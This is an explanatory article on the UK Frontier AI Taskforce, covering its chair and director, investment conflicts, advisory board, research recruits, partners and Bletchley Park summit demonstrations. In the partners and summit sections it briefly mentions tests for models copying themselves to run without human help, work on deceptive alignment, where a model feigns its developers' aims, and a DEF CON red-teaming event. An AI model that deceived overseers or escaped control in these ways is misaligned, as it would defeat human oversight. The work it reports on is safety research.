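# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: its leaders, advisory board and research team

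## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and who led it?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government unit that recruited AI researchers so that officials could test the most capable AI models for danger. It operated from June to November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with initial funding of £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was its unpaid chair, and Ollie Ilott, a career civil servant, ran it as director. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

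"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The unit's first name, the Foundation Model Taskforce, referred to the broader class of general-purpose systems trained on massive data sets, whether or not they lead the field. The Taskforce wanted people from two neighbouring fields, model evaluation and AI alignment. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do. For the Taskforce, this mainly meant testing whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm, for instance by writing malicious software or by making biological weapons easier to build. AI alignment is concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

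### Why the government wanted its own testers

Hogarth set out the reasoning to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023, in evidence printed as *Large language models* (2023). He argued that Britain could draw on a great deal of expertise in universities and the public sector when it had to decide how to regulate embryo research. In AI, he said, some of the best academics had left over the previous decade for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where they could raise the money for computing power that universities lacked. By 2023 private companies defined the frontier and judged the safety of their own products.

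Hogarth gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI tested before release and described in a "system card", a summary of the tests and the reasons for thinking the release appropriate. Hogarth called this an earnest effort, but still a case of a company "marking their own homework", and thought that untenable for such a consequential technology. Hogarth's remedy was state capacity, meaning a government's own ability to understand and test these systems without relying on the developers' claims.

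Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State for DSIT, gave further reasons when the Taskforce became AISI. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the same committee that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Some tests also required secret knowledge about weapons or national security, and a private firm that ran them might get into legal trouble. Ministers would also struggle to write good policy for a technology they did not understand.

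I think it is fair to call this a strong case for independent testing, but the independence had a limit.

The Taskforce could evaluate only the models that companies gave it access to. The UK government announced Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and reported that AI companies had committed to give the unit "early or priority access" to their models. That access depended on the companies keeping their promise, and Donelan said explicitly that AISI would not be a regulator.

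### From announcement to institute

The taskforce was initially meant to build British AI capabilities as well as to work on safety. According to the timeline in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the government announced a taskforce on 29 March 2023 to build British capabilities in foundation models. On 24 April it committed the £100 million, with stated aims that included "sovereign capabilities" and the adoption of safe models across the economy. The emphasis then shifted toward safety. On 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the government named Hogarth as chair.

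The Taskforce took its new name on 7 September. Ministers told Parliament that the name acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The Lords committee saw the whole sequence of events as a shift from balancing innovation with risk towards a primary focus on safety. When Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, put a version of this view to Hogarth, he resisted it. He said the Taskforce had not given up on the opportunities but faced "a sequencing challenge", and was putting national security risks first because neglecting them could do so much harm. Harding also asked how he planned to spend the money. He said he would spend it primarily on recruiting expert researchers, but added later in the session that this described only the first 11 weeks.

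Sunak announced AISI on 26 October, and the summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day, Donelan wrote to the Lords to explain that the Taskforce was moving into a more permanent structure. Hogarth stayed on as chair.

### The investor and the official

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He knew the AI companies and researchers, but he had no experience of running part of a government department. He was also short of time, and told the Lords that he was doing the job "on top of my day job". He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for DSIT, which was unusually direct access for a unit of this size.

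Before joining the Taskforce, Ilott had been deputy principal private secretary in Downing Street, leading the office that handles the Prime Minister's domestic business, according to the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He had also led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team during the first year of the pandemic, and managed officials who worked on the Brexit talks and on getting the Brexit laws through Parliament. DSIT's *Ollie Ilott*, his official biography, says he had earlier been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.

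Hogarth, an investor, wrote in the progress report that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'". He praised Ilott, a career official, for his ability to recruit and shape teams. He also credited Ilott with "General Groves" energy, after Leslie Groves, the American army officer who organised the Manhattan Project while the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed its scientific laboratory. The comparison is grand, but it describes how the two men divided the work. Hogarth had a good name among researchers and could persuade them to come, while Ilott had to get job offers, contracts and computers through a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Ilott's recent years in Downing Street presumably helped when the department needed a push.

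The government had presented the Taskforce as a copy of the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, with the same "agility and delegated authority". Delegated authority let the chair and the unit make decisions quickly, but they still had to follow the ordinary rules on public money. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for a department's spending. The Taskforce's costs went into DSIT's annual accounts, under the same Treasury controls as other departmental spending, and DSIT ministers answered for the unit in Parliament. Its appointees had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest and, after they left, the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs people may take after public service.

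### Hogarth's investments

The conflicts policy was immediately difficult to apply because Hogarth, the new chair, owned shares in companies whose products the Taskforce might test. When the government announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to mitigations, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but it did not name the companies.

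Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, raised the matter at the September hearing. Hogarth told her that he and Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary, had reviewed every investment he had made, identified those within the Taskforce's scope and agreed what to do about each. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and giving up valuable shares for it. Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps, as much for his protection as anyone's. He welcomed the idea but said the involvement of commercial organisations was a reason to wait until the sales were complete.

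Testimony from another witness on the panel at that hearing shows why she had a point. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, told the peers that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth held shares in Stability AI, among other companies. Nothing suggests that anything improper followed from this, but listeners needed to know about the shareholding to judge how much weight to give Brooks's praise.

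Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures. She said it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it, but offered a summary and a meeting instead. In the summary, she named no companies and described the department as still "putting in place" the mitigations, four months after Hogarth took the job.

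Criticism outside Parliament was blunter. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which carried an investigation by the campaign group The Citizens, warned on 30 October that private interests could unduly influence the Taskforce. The Citizens based the charge on the backgrounds of the Taskforce's members. Those backgrounds are evidence of a risk and justify asking questions, but they do not establish that anyone's interests changed a decision.

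The Lords committee looked at Hogarth's case more closely, questioning him in public and Munby in private. In February 2024, when Hogarth had been in post for almost eight months, it reported that it had seen no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. The peers commended him for accepting a financial loss. They criticised the government for setting no deadline for confirming in public that the mitigations were complete, and for releasing too little about the kinds of mitigation it was using. They recommended that the government publish more about the arrangements for senior AI roles, and confirm within six months of an appointment that the measures were in place.

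The government replied to the committee on 2 May 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Large language models* page. DSIT first published Hogarth's entry in its register of interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair.

The entry, DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, is far more specific than Munby's letter. Four of his holdings fell within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He disposed of the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had judged it to be out of scope. The price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than the value on the day of the sale. He therefore could not profit from a rise in AI shares during his time in office, including any rise that the Taskforce's own work might cause.

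Instead of selling his shareholding in Stability AI, Hogarth "made arrangements" under which he would receive no personal financial gain from it. The entry includes no explanation of how these arrangements worked or why he did not simply sell. It also omits the amounts and dates of the sales of his other holdings.

Hogarth also promised to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information from the job to outside interests. He remained a general partner at Plural, but agreed to take no part there in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. He also agreed to have no direct economic interest in those companies, except for passive minority holdings through a collective fund.

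These arrangements deal well with the most obvious kind of conflict, in which an official's decision raises the value of his own shares, but they do less about other kinds. Plural remained free to invest in AI, and outsiders cannot easily check that a chair keeps what he learns to himself. Much also depended on what the department counted as within "scope", so Munby's promise of regular checks as the work developed was important. Selling shares also does not change the outlook that somebody brings from an industry. The Lords committee treated that as a separate problem, and asked DSIT for stronger safeguards against groupthink and regulatory capture, the tendency of officials to adopt the views of the companies they oversee.

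### Who leads now

Hogarth's role was a direct ministerial appointment, a type that DSIT (2024) described as usually short-term and advisory. His lasted much longer than the Taskforce did. When the register of appointments was published in October 2024, *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December* (Krupa and Hersey, 2024) reported that his term had only weeks left. The department then reappointed him, and the register, last updated in February 2025, lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025.

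It is unclear who chairs AISI now. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published that September, announces her appointment but does not mention a chair. Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons.

The institute's name and place in government have changed too. As Secretary of State, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

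Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, which is easily confused with the Frontier AI Taskforce. The 2026 body directs the government's overall AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across the public sector, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* of 24 July. AISI still tests frontier models. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it politically. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model.

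In August 2025 Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI, responsible for AISI as well as for the economic opportunities of the technology. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him at the institute as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the choice as a sign that AISI's focus on national security would last. In August 2026 Ilott was appointed to lead the 2026 AI Taskforce as its senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). AISI now has two directors in his old place, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's heads on 30 November.

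## Who sat on the expert advisory board, and what is known of its work?

The Taskforce announced an expert advisory board of seven people on 7 September 2023, the day it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers soon called the board the External Advisory Board. Hogarth introduced the members in the Taskforce's first progress report and said he wanted AI researchers and senior security figures on the same board because some risks from frontier models were matters of national security.

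| Member | Post in September 2023 | What the member could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | Scientific judgement, as a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's models, and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Knowledge of AI alignment, and of OpenAI, where he had led the language model alignment team |
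| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | Experience of countering terrorists, cyber-criminals and hostile states |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | Eighteen years in the civil service, including work on online harms and crime |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Scientific advice on security, and earlier experience of founding and funding technology companies |
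| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Knowledge of how patients and doctors use chatbots |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science | A link between the Taskforce, the summit and ARIA, and a background in start-ups as co-founder of Entrepreneur First |

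Three of the board's seven members, Keast-Butler, Collins and van Someren, were serving national security officials. They were the largest group, ahead of the two AI researchers. Clifford represented the Prime Minister and chaired a public agency. Only Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard came from outside government, although the board's name suggests it was external. None of the seven worked for a frontier AI company at the time.

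A serving official such as the head of GCHQ can put a new unit in touch with people who hold security clearances and know how real attacks work, but she is less likely to criticise the unit in public if it does its job badly.

Five days after the announcement, Hogarth explained to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee why the board combined AI researchers with security officials (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said companies had so far tried to work out the dangers of cyber and biological attacks by themselves, without the officials who had spent their careers on such threats. He believed that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before.

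AI researchers know how to draw out what a model can do, but may not know which information would help somebody make a weapon. Security specialists may know that but not how to test a model for it, which is a good reason to mix the two groups.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, supported the Taskforce but wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The United States had recently put its own task force under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Lawrence also thought Britain should work closely with Canada, since the United States could ignore either country acting alone.

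### The missing ethicist

Baroness Harding told Hogarth at the same hearing that his board had no ethicist and nobody from "civic society". He had used embryo research as an example, and she pointed out that Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry into it, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Several of the peers had spent months on online safety, and Harding asked how the Taskforce would protect vulnerable people in everyday life.

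The Warnock comparison is strong. Biologists could explain what was possible with embryos, but somebody still had to judge what society should allow. Testing AI also involves such judgements. A unit that spends its first months on biological weapons has decided to leave other harms, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, until later. That may be the right decision, but expertise in AI or weapons is not enough to settle it.

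Hogarth asked for patience, saying the board was still a work in progress and he would announce more members in due course. He defended putting security first by arguing that security failures hurt ordinary people too. His example was WannaCry, a ransomware attack that he said had caused £90 million of damage and shut down processes at over 80 NHS trusts. He also said Stokes-Lampard could describe, from the front line, what happens when patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Harding agreed that he had answered her question, but suggested he reflect on the broader social and cultural problems.

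The WannaCry example does show that national security and everyday life are hard to separate. Stokes-Lampard is a weaker answer, because although she could speak about medicine with authority and a doctor has practical experience of ethical problems, one doctor cannot stand in for the charities and campaign groups that Harding had in mind. Later that month, in a written answer to the Lords titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Camrose (2023) described the board as coming from the national security community, industry and the "third sector", meaning charities and other non-profits. That description is just about defensible, since Christiano's ARC was a non-profit, but an alignment laboratory does not represent the public.

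The government does not appear to have kept its promise to add more members to the board. Hogarth did not mention the board in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report on 30 October. Neither did Donelan when she wrote three days later to the committee on which Harding sat. In February, Hogarth (2024) named new research directors but no new advisers in *AI Safety Institute*.

The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) is the last document that might realistically have named a new board member. In it, Hogarth thanked the board, "including – but not limited to" Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins. That wording could cover new members, but it could equally refer to the other four original members.

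The Taskforce did respond to concerns like Harding's in its research. It recruited a specialist in social harms in October 2023 and made societal harm one of the four subjects of its summit demonstrations. This work was worthwhile but doesn't fully answer her, because researchers can study social harm without having much say over the unit's priorities. An outside adviser might have helped with that.

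Ethical advice was also becoming scarcer elsewhere in government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), created in 2018, had an advisory board that dealt with more everyday problems of AI. The Record reported that the government disbanded that board in September 2023 without a public announcement. The CDEI board closed on 9 September, two days after Hogarth's board was unveiled and three days before Harding raised her objection.

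The AI Council, another group of outside advisers, also ended that year. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, an answer to a parliamentary question, DSIT minister Scully (2023) said the department would set up a wider group of experts and invite the Council's members to join. This gives the government some defence for having a specialised board, since ministers could get broader advice elsewhere. But Scully described the wider group as separate from the Taskforce, so it would not necessarily have influenced what the Taskforce tested.

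### A thin public record

Ministers described the board's job only in general terms. Camrose expected it to help guide the Taskforce's safety research before the summit. After the summit, the board's task was to advise AISI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Neither description makes clear whether the members approved research plans, saw test results, or only gave advice when Hogarth asked for it.

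The parliamentary question that Scully answered included a request for the terms of reference of both the AI Council and the Taskforce. He described the Council's terms but gave none for the Taskforce or its advisers. Web searches turn up no minutes of the board's meetings or freedom of information replies about it. In his announcement, Hogarth gave no meeting dates and did not say whether members would be paid.

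According to published minutes, members of the CDEI's board warned that the term "AI safety" was ambiguous and needed a clear definition before the summit. Staff explained that, for the Taskforce and the summit, "safety" referred to long-term frontier risks. If Hogarth's advisers ever questioned the government's priorities in this way, there seems to be no public record of it.

Some secrecy would be reasonable for a board that included the director of GCHQ. Discussions of how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons should probably stay private, but there seems to be less reason to withhold the number of meetings or who attended them.

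In May 2024, Hogarth thanked the members for supporting AISI over the previous year, which is evidence that they did something, but he gave no example of advice that changed a decision. Bengio's scientific reputation and Keast-Butler's rank don't show that the board had influence, since eminent people sit on boards that rarely meet as well as on important ones.

It is also unclear whether the board still exists. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's web page listing its leaders did not mention an advisory board. The omission proves little, given how quietly the government closed the CDEI's board. The same page listed Hogarth as the institute's chair, so he seems to have stayed on beyond the December 2025 date in DSIT's register.

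### Bengio and Christiano after 2023

Bengio's best-documented work with AISI was on the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired under an appointment separate from his advisory board role. The report began as a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI that the countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the review, and AISI supplied the secretariat, the staff who support the chair and organise the work.

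The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might reduce them. It also sets out where scientists disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. The AI Safety Institute compared the project with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. According to the report, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025.

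The project has an international panel of expert advisers, which is easy to confuse with the Taskforce's board. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part in the panel's first meeting in early 2024. Bengio dealt regularly with AISI's staff through his role in the report, but that does not show what he did on the Taskforce's board.

Christiano later worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that housed the American counterpart of AISI. He then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. A former adviser to the British testers now helps to oversee one of the companies whose models they test. He took that position well after the Taskforce had ended, and it is not evidence of bias in his advice in 2023. It does show how small the field is, since people who understand frontier AI well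 enough to advise a government have usually worked for a developer or may do so later.

### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford worked with the government for longer. After representing Rishi Sunak at the summit, he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's government and became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. He left that post in June 2025, and Leung succeeded him (Data Centre Review, *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025).

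The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* in October 2024, 13 months after he joined the advisory board. An update in February 2025 showed that he had sold his shares in Faculty, an AI company that had been a Taskforce partner since 2023 and in which Hogarth had also held a stake. This is a good argument for publishing advisers' interests when they join, although it does not show that Clifford had any say in the partnership.

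On 2 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Clifford as its managing director of international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead its work with governments outside North America as part of a 70-person policy team. Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He intended to remain chair of ARIA.

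Anthropic expected criticism to be manageable. It told the press that Clifford would withdraw from any matter involving the company and had agreed the arrangement with ARIA and the business ministry. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports the company's point that ARIA's executives, rather than its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes.

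Dame Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the plan "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and she worried that commercially valuable information might reach Anthropic, even by accident. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

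Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA three days later. In a post quoted by Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, he wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work. Onwurah called the decision right but still wanted an explanation of how the situation arose. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, contrasted Clifford's account with the Guardian's report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The two accounts are compatible, since the pressure could have led him to choose to resign.

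The science minister told Onwurah in reply that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August with the department's interim permanent secretary (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to give the company an advantage. He would now remain as chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor.

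For those last two months the department added stricter rules. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and had to report every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. It seems odd that a brief handover needed tighter rules than an arrangement with no announced end. McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards, but also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough.

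Anthropic's argument about who controls ARIA's spending has some merit, because a chair who does not award grants has fewer chances to favour an employer. But chairs also learn about an agency's plans and help set its direction, and recusal is difficult when so much of the agency's work concerns AI.

Onwurah and McDonald discussed only ARIA, not Clifford's role on the Taskforce's advisory board. AISI tests Anthropic's models, so if Clifford was still the board's vice-chair when he started his new job, he was advising the testers while working for a company whose models they test. That would be a more direct conflict than the one at ARIA. There was no such conflict if he had already left the board, but outsiders cannot tell whether he had without a current list of its members.

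## Who were the first researchers, and where did they come from?

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only AI researcher at DSIT when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. He had worked at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and before that as a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco. Donelan recruited him as an adviser, and he paused his PhD to join the department in April, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that Rajkumar had "dropped out", but he later returned to his PhD.

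Hogarth and Rajkumar began recruiting for the Taskforce in July. One candidate told them they might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led an alignment team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth told this story in February 2024, when he announced that Irving was joining.

### The research leads

The Taskforce named two academics on 7 September 2023. Yarin Gal, head of Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, became Research Director and kept his post as an associate professor. BusinessCloud called him the first person to hold the title. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, led a research group on deep learning and AI alignment. The two men were to build a team to investigate risks such as cyber-attacks. Hogarth never connected Gal with a particular test or paper in his progress reports, so it is hard to say what Gal himself did.

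Krueger's arrangement was looser. He would help the Taskforce scope its research programme before the summit, in a role BusinessCloud described as consultative. Yet CIFAR, the Canadian organisation that appointed him to a research chair in 2025, lists him as a former Research Director in its profile *David Krueger*. He may have received the title after September, although Hogarth did not use it when announcing his departure.

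The Frontier AI Taskforce announced Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury next, in its second progress report on 30 October. The summit was two days away, so they probably had little time to shape the work shown there.

Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. She had focused on regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future models. Her Oxford doctorate was also about AI governance. Hogarth wrote three months later that she had "already created enormous value", but gave no examples.

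Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she had co-founded. She had previously led Twitter's machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team. In 2023 she led a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where volunteers tried to make AI models misbehave. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had told the Lords in September about what was evidently the same event, where he said participants sent hundreds of thousands of messages to the models. At the Taskforce, Chowdhury was going to work on safety infrastructure and ways to measure AI's effects on society.

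Her exact position is unclear. In October, Hogarth said she would be "working with the Taskforce" but gave no title. In February, he wrote that he had announced her as a Research Director in October, and that they had now agreed to find other ways to collaborate. If she was a Research Director, AISI lost one of its most senior researchers within about three months. Hogarth said the change was "in part" to let her concentrate on other projects, and did not give the other reasons. He seems to be the only person who has published an explanation for her departure or Krueger's.

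### Recruits and partners

By mid-September Hogarth had ten researchers with expertise in frontier AI. They had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations. Redwood Research is a non-profit alignment laboratory, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

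Hogarth did not name these recruits or say how many came from each place. "Experience from" DeepMind could mean several years as a senior scientist or a summer as an intern, so the list is better evidence of the Taskforce's professional network than of how senior the recruits were.

The Taskforce had also worked with 11 outside organisations by the end of October. It announced eight of them in its two progress reports. The other three, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, received contracts that month (IT Security Guru, *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, 2023).

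| Partner | What it was to do for the Taskforce |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assess dangerous abilities that models might soon acquire |
| Redwood Research and RAND | Contribute to the same line of work |
| Trail of Bits | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of models' social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists |
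| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | Study how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields |
| Apollo Research | Study how people might lose control of AI systems |
| OpenMined | Build infrastructure for safety research shared between governments and AI organisations |

These partnerships gave the Taskforce access to people it had not hired. Heidy Khlaaf led the work at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company. She specialised in checking software whose failure could endanger people, and at OpenAI had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model. Dan Hendrycks and his team at CAIS helped in the run-up to the summit.

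The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology, seconded its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the Taskforce. They worked for the Taskforce while the Project remained their employer. This was a sensible way to get specialists quickly, since the Taskforce could not match industry salaries.

However, the partnerships made the Taskforce less independent. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, looking for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The government wanted a neutral check on the companies, but it got some of its expertise from an organisation they had used themselves. There were few alternatives in 2023, and ARC Evals' experience with unreleased models was valuable. Even so, a government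 that relies on the same small group of testers as the companies is likely to miss the problems those testers miss.

### The summit demonstrations

The first public product of this mixed group was a set of ten-minute demonstrations on the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit. The researchers and their partners covered four subjects:

- misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm
- societal harm
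- loss of human control over AI systems
- unpredictable progress, where models gain abilities that nobody expected

Apollo Research, which studied "deceptive alignment", had been helping the Taskforce with the third subject. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The societal harm demonstration fitted the work Siddarth and Huang had come to do, although Hogarth did not say who prepared each presentation.

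Before the summit he predicted that these would be the "most compelling and nuanced" presentations of frontier AI risks by any government. He did not describe the methods or results in his progress reports, so the prediction is difficult to check. In February he said the demonstrations, together with a government discussion paper on AI risk, had led nine leading AI companies to agree to let governments test their next models, and had led ministers to make the Taskforce permanent as AISI.

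The demonstrations may have helped, but the companies had already promised the Taskforce access in June, and Sunak announced AISI six days before anyone at the summit saw the demonstrations. More plausibly, they strengthened decisions already under way. They were still useful because ministers from other countries could watch a government team explain the risks instead of hearing about them only from developers.

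Hogarth also reported that the research team and its partners had written "hundreds of papers at top conferences", including recent ones on how language models fail to generalise and on using public opinion to set rules for a model's behaviour. The total is better evidence of the quality of the people than of the Taskforce's output, since a unit 18 weeks old could not have produced hundreds of papers and the count included its partners' work.

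### Was it a single-discipline team?

At the September hearing, Baroness Harding objected to the lack of an ethicist and also told Hogarth that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force". She said that great innovations in modern science happen where disciplines meet, and she could not see how he would design guardrails for the technology with only AI researchers.

Hogarth pointed again to the national security experts he was bringing in, and called this a first step toward a more diverse group. He had learned from building start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done, and the summit was only seven weeks away.

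His point about focus was reasonable, but his answer did not fully address the objection. The security experts he named sat on the advisory board or worked elsewhere in government, so they could advise the researchers, but that is different from designing experiments with them every day. The secondments of Siddarth and Huang, which he had announced five days earlier, would have been a better answer, but he did not mention them.

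Lawrence raised a related problem at the same hearing. He said a central group of specialists can absorb new technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. At Amazon, where he had worked, machine learning specialists joined the teams that understood and owned a problem, because specialists working separately built things that did not work. He thought a central group had to choose its projects very carefully. He had chaired a group that suggested ideas to one such group, and some of those ideas involved working closely with staff in places such as government call centres.

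The Taskforce had experienced officials as well as scientists. Nate Burnikell, its Head of Safety, had worked on the government's Covid response and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. He later led AISI's research and evaluation teams. Officials like him could help with the problem Lawrence described, but they did not supply the social science Harding had in mind.

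Her criticism was largely fair in September and less so by the following February. Leung brought expertise in governance. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, then joined as Research Director to lead work on societal impacts. Irving's appointment gave AISI three Research Directors, of whom Gal and Irving came from machine learning. Hogarth had told Harding that broader work would come later, and these appointments give him some support.

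But the social research started slowly. The Taskforce relied first on two people on loan and then on Chowdhury, whose role soon ended. Summerfield's programme was also narrower than the concerns Harding had raised. AISI planned to measure how conversations with AI affect people and what they use it for at home and at work. As a cognitive scientist, Summerfield was well placed to study whether a chatbot changes people's beliefs, but he was less obviously the first choice to study discrimination or the concentration of power. Donelan had suggested wider possibilities in November, such as platforms for gathering the public's views and techniques to find bias in training data.

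### Effective altruism and the AI companies

The sharpest criticism of the team concerned its outlook and connections. A report on the summit by The Citizens (2023) described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of the movement's main donors have funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. The Citizens argued that a focus on a distant apocalypse suited both these donors and the technology companies, because it drew attention away from bias, monopoly and disinformation.

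Of the four people the group examined, only Krueger was part of the research effort. Bengio, Christiano and Clifford were advisers. The Citizens listed five grants to Krueger, totalling $2.34 million, from funders connected with effective altruism. They included $1 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Krueger had also helped to arrange a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila, where he had studied under Bengio, and had been a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism careers organisation.

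Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. That wording could mislead, because academic grants of this size usually pay for students, staff and computing rather than the professor's private expenses.

But the critics were right about Krueger's outlook. His stated aim is to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, and he was helping to choose what the Taskforce would study. He may well have held this view before anyone funded it, so the grants do not show that donors bought his opinion. The Citizens' better question was why the government had not also chosen researchers with a different view of AI. If most of the people setting a research agenda agree about which risks matter, they may neglect other risks without any improper motive.

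The partnership with ARC Evals raised a more ordinary conflict of interest, because ARC Evals was part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and Christiano was also a Taskforce adviser. The Citizens reported that the centre had received extensive funding from bodies linked to effective altruism. There is no evidence that Christiano influenced the choice of partner, but the government should have explained how it handled the overlap. DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked what its conflicts policy meant in practice.

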